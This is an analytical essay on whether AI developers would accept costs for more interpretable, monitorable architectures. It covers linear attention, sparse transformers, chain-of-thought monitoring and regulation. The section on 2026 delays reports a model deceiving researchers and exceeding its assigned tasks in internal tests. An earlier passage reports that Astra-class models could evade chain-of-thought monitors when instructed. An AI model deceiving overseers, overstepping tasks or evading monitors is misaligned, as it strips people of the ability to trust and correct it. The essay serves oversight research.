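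MiniMax did not return to linear attention for its next model. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes a company diagram of a new sparse attention mechanism, which reads only a selection of the earlier tokens. The AI community took the diagram to be a preview of M3. It listed speedups of 9.7 times for processing a million-token prompt and 15.6 times for generating text after it. Developers who want to handle long texts more efficiently therefore have an alternative to recurrent layers.

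The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are divided in the same way. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are hybrids with delta-rule layers, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax's models build on softmax attention. None of these is fully linear. Outsiders don't know which kinds of attention layer the strongest closed models contain.

### The price of each option

The next table compares the three options on the measures for which Gated DeltaNet figures are available. The rows come from different experiments, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The memory figures are calculated from the layer sizes Merrill and colleagues list, for a 32-layer model in which groups of softmax heads share keys and values. The time is for one training step in Cerruti and colleagues' experiments.

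| | Pure linear | Hybrid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall, 1.3 billion parameters | 30.6% | 39.0% | 37.0% |
| Loss on ordinary text, 350 million parameters | 2.397 | 2.321 | 2.349 |
| Time per training step, 32,000 tokens | 0.96 s | 1.56 s | 3.37 s |
| Memory for one text of 32,000 tokens | 34 MiB | 1.0 GiB | 4.0 GiB |

The time saved depends on the length of the text. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time per step almost tripled for softmax but rose by only 8 per cent for the pure model. At 4,000 tokens, pure Kimi Delta Attention, which had the lowest loss of the pure models, trained more slowly than softmax.

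Apart from the problems MiniMax reported, models that mix linear and softmax attention seem to lose little capability and often gain some, but an auditor has to examine two kinds of memory. A pure softmax model has only one kind, but it needs more memory and time to run.

The fully linear model is the easiest to analyse and needs the least compute on long texts, but it is the least reliable at copying exact details. An email assistant constantly has to copy addresses, dates and file names without error. This weakness would barely show up in average loss, so a developer who wanted the model for its transparency would have to test recall separately, at the text lengths users need.

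Auditors might also want to give up the delta rule, since it makes each token's weight depend on the keys of all later tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested this in a pure model with 1.3 billion parameters, replacing the delta rule in Gated DeltaNet-2 with additive writes and keeping the gates. Average recall fell from 29.9 to 29.1 per cent, and perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 15.90 to 16.28. Success at finding a long identifier in 2,000 tokens of text fell further, from 89.8 to 72.1 per cent.

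The largest pure delta-rule models in these comparisons have 1.6 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The experiments therefore can't show whether the recall gap would shrink or grow at Kimi K3's size.

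## Would developers choose an architecture for the sake of oversight?

Some of the largest open-weight models use delta-rule layers, but no developer of a large model seems to have given oversight as a reason for adopting linear attention. Moonshot AI, the Olmo Hybrid team and MiniMax all judged their designs by performance and cost.

Whether developers would choose an architecture for the sake of oversight depends on what they would have to give up. If the most auditable design is also the cheapest, they will adopt it whether or not they care about audits. If it needs a few per cent more computing power, as Riggs's experiment suggests for tensor transformers, they will adopt it only if they value auditability. If it sets them back by a whole generation of models, they will have to value auditability more than their place in the market.

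### When the readable design is also the cheap one

A safer method's alignment tax is the performance lost by using it. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a negative tax. Training a model on the quality of each step in a mathematical solution, which people can check, worked better than training it only on the final answer. The researchers hoped this would lead more developers to adopt the method, since any tax may discourage them, but they did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

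Hybrids also seem to help oversight by luck, because the layers that save memory happen to have a linear update. But developers keep only the parts of the design that improve performance or efficiency. They replaced plain additive attention, the easiest kind to audit, with versions that use gates and the delta rule, and they kept some softmax layers.

The same incentive can make models harder to oversee. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeats some of its layers, a technique called recurrent depth. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reports that studies have found such models can match standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Kahn adds that hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy by training on a model's outputs. A company that considers only cost and secrecy therefore has two reasons to choose the less readable design.

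### Designs made for interpretability

Anthropic tried in 2022 to make MLP layers more readable by changing their activation function. Its softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\text{softmax}(x)$$

If four neurons receive the inputs 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The largest output is about 80 times each of the others, while the largest input was only four times the others. This discourages the network from spreading one feature over many neurons. In randomised, blinded experiments, people could describe what a neuron responded to substantially more often in these models than in ordinary ones, and these models performed about as well.

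However, Anthropic also found signs that SoLU made some features more readable by hiding others. A normalisation step after SoLU can scale up small outputs, so weakly active neurons can still carry information. An auditor who looked only at the readable neurons might wrongly believe they had seen everything. Also, if a network benefits from storing more features than it has neurons, forcing each neuron to have one meaning should either harm its performance or require a larger network.

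SoLU did not become a standard component. Three years later, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* instead trained a readable substitute for the MLP layers of an existing model. So requiring little sacrifice was not enough to get a readable design adopted when its benefit was in doubt. The benefit of linear attention is also in doubt, because its exact shares have not yet proved a good guide to what a trained model will do.

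In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers changed the weights instead of the activation function. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its ability to do a simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar prediction error. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

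A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning that people can state and check, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The tests covered a sparse model trained on code, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m.

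A sparse model can cost more than a dense model with similar prediction error, because graphics processors are built to multiply full matrices and save little time when a matrix's zeros are scattered. The 2026 paper treats sparse models as a testbed for methods that researchers might later apply to dense ones. OpenAI has not said that any of its products use sparse models.

The start-up Guide Labs has built a language model designed to be interpretable. That choice is easier for a company that sells interpretability than for one whose customers compare benchmark scores, so it is weak evidence of what the largest developers would do.

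### What developers have said about readable reasoning

Developers have said far more about the chain of thought than about attention layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper whose signatories included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, recommended that developers of frontier models consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The signatories did not commit their companies to anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since recommended that developers publish monitorability evaluations and report the results for each model.

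OpenAI then studied the trade-offs of making models easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly lets pass. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and passes 80 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The tests covered 24 environments. Monitors did better when models reasoned at greater length, so, according to a summary by Particle.news, a developer can improve oversight by using more computing power each time the model runs.

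A developer can adjust this trade-off from day to day and limit it to risky tasks, but must choose an architecture before training and keep it for the life of the model.

OpenAI researchers made the clearest statement so far about architecture in reply to the September 2026 reports about Astra. They said the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible, Kahn reports. If so, a leading developer gave up some of the benefit of an efficient design for the sake of oversight. But OpenAI made the statement only after the press had revealed the design, and outsiders can't tell how much efficiency it gave up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

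OpenAI agrees that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. In one test, researchers told models to follow a rule about what to write in their chain of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. A model with this much control over its chain of thought may also be able to leave out what a monitor is meant to detect. OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when instructed to try, though it found no sign that they could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text.

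The company attributes the decline to greater intelligence and denies that recurrent depth caused it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* disputes this because the drop was larger than earlier trends predicted. The cause affects how much a developer could achieve by committing to an architecture. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". If he is right, a developer could keep a standard transformer and still lose the ability to monitor the model's reasoning.

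As possible remedies, Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI could extend chain-of-thought monitoring, monitor the model's internal activations, or get models to write down more of their reasoning, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). None of these changes the architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) supports the third, reporting that an additional training objective made chains of thought more informative to monitors, whether or not the models' monitorability had deteriorated. It is still unknown how well the gain survives further training or a model that tries to evade monitoring. As long as such methods look promising, developers have little reason to start again with a different kind of layer.

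In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI also writes, "We remain committed to maintaining monitorability", but warns that its efforts may not succeed. This commitment includes no threshold that would stop a release. OpenAI has also declined to give the public access to Astra's mode without written reasoning, so outside researchers cannot measure for themselves how much the model can do in that mode. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covers all four.

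### The delays of 2026

Developers' actions are better evidence than their statements of how much they would give up for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its safety standards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

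Anthropic announced its own delay two weeks later. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

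A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland et al., *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

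A rough calculation puts these delays on the same scale as an architectural penalty. Suppose a design needs $c$ times as much computing power to reach a given capability, and the computing power a developer can use grows by a factor of $g$ each year. The developer then reaches each level of capability later by

$$\text{lag in years}=\frac{\log c}{\log g}$$

With fourfold growth each year, which is an assumption for illustration, the lags are:

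| Extra computing power needed | Lag |
|---|---|
| 4% (Riggs's result for a tensor transformer) | 10 days |
| 15% (the worst case in Riggs's estimate) | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 3.5 months |
| 10 times as much in total | 20 months |

On this measure, Anthropic's six weeks correspond to a penalty of about 17 per cent, slightly more than Riggs's worst case. A 50 per cent penalty would set a company back by the few months that separate the leading companies. The calculation assumes the penalty is the same at every scale, although Riggs measured it only in small models.

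However, a company's willingness to accept a delay does not show that it would accept an architectural penalty of the same size. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the six weeks and may recover some of the lost time. An architectural penalty applies to every model the company trains, and if the design is also slower to run, each answer costs more to produce. Extra computing power may not make up for some losses, such as the weaker recall of a fixed-size memory.

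A delay is also easier to justify than a less capable architecture. OpenAI had observed deception in a particular model, and Anthropic had a list of improvements to make. A developer who chose the less capable architecture would give up capability for a better chance of finding problems that nobody had yet seen, using methods that haven't been shown to find them.

### Who would accept a lasting cost?

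Competition makes it hard for a developer to keep accepting a disadvantage for the sake of oversight, even if it believes in the benefit. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank IAPS, describes this as a coordination problem. All developers might be better off if everyone kept their models monitorable, but each fears that rivals who don't will overtake it. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy recurrent depth and take it further. Pachocki also wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", but one "kicked off by confused reporting", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

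Amodei answers that companies also compete to look responsible. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Anthropic asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media can have a similar effect. The effect is strongest when the leading company starts the practice.

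This kind of pressure is unlikely to make developers adopt a more readable architecture. A recruit can praise a published safety test, but the leading closed developers keep their designs secret, and most customers could not tell a bilinear layer from a SwiGLU layer. If the readable design made the model worse, the company that adopted it might also lose the lead that gives competitors a reason to follow its example.

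Customers such as hospitals or banks could require a supplier to show which part of a record led a model to its recommendation, and to support this with tests that change the record. The contract need not specify an architecture, so suppliers would have reason to choose whichever one met the requirement most cheaply. At present that would probably not be linear attention, because an auditor can delete a sentence from the record and rerun any model.

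A developer could also use the readable model only where mistakes are most dangerous, as the title of Riggs's essay on black boxes for low stakes suggests. The developer would then lose capability in only part of its business. But high-stakes work often needs the most capable model, and work with medical records and legal contracts requires exact copying, which is where pure linear models are weakest. A bilinear model with enough attention over the whole text might suit such work better, though nobody has yet tested one at a useful size.

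### Rules that mention architecture

Shared rules would remove the fear of falling behind, at least among the companies they bind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with careful technical specifications. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) calls for outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce commitments like OpenAI's as requirements, according to a summary by AInauten.

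Existing rules deal with architecture mainly through disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and key design choices, with the reasons for those choices. Under the EU's code of practice, the evaluations called for in the 2025 joint paper become part of a report to the EU's AI Office, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. A regulator could therefore learn that a company had switched to a less readable design. Neither text appears to require or forbid any particular kind of layer, or to reward developers for choosing one that is easier to inspect.

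The American proposals also concentrate on tests and access. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Amodei's outline for legislation covers risk assessments, audits, limits on the pace of development, and evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could see a design before the company trains the model, when the design is still easy to change.

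The most detailed plan for architecture is Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It asks companies to do three things:

- Report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and let outsiders verify the figures. The verifiers could interview employees instead of seeing the design.
- Share evidence of how monitorability changes with architecture and training, and let outside experts run their own tests.
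- Publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, including how the company trades performance against monitorability.

Redwood Research wants the reports to cover prototypes because a company can drop a design more easily early in its research. No company seems to have published such a policy yet. A company that did would have to say how much loss of performance it would accept, which the statements about Astra don't specify.

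Participants in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion about hidden reasoning, disagree over what a binding rule should measure. A rule based on monitorability scores measures what people care about, but companies might train their models to do well on the test. An architectural rule is harder to game and applies before training, but it can flag harmless features, as the high depth score for DeepSeek's normalisation showed. One participant suggested combining the two.

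The appropriate kind of rule also depends on the cost. *On Keeping Chains of Thought Monitorable* suggests that voluntary commitments could be enough if the cost is relatively low. A higher cost would call for laws, and a very high one for international agreements, since a national law leaves foreign competitors free to use the cheaper design. Chinese companies make the delta-rule models with the most parameters, so an American or European rule alone would not determine which architectures developers use worldwide.

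The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A law based on that principle would not necessarily favour linear attention, because the rules under discussion aim to keep reasoning in readable text, and a softmax transformer does that at least as well as a delta-rule model.

### A readable model for research

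A developer could also train a readable model only to study it, and keep selling the more capable one. OpenAI's work on sparse transformers includes a method for this. The researchers start with an existing dense model and train a sparse one along with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' internal values. They train the bridges so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. This pushes the sparse model toward the same intermediate results as the dense one, whereas two separately trained models might compute different ones.

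The same idea could work with a fully linear or bilinear model in place of the sparse one, although no one appears to have tried it. The transplant between Qwen and Granite models showed that fitted matrices can sometimes carry one layer's output into a different kind of network. But in the experiments by Arora and colleagues, architectures with similar accuracy had learned different mechanisms, so an explanation drawn from the stand-in may not hold for the deployed model. The auditor would have to confirm each one by intervening in the deployed model. Because a linear stand-in has weaker recall, it might also help the auditor explain why an email assistant decided to forward a file but not how it retrieved the address. The developer would need an additional training run, but the product would be unaffected.
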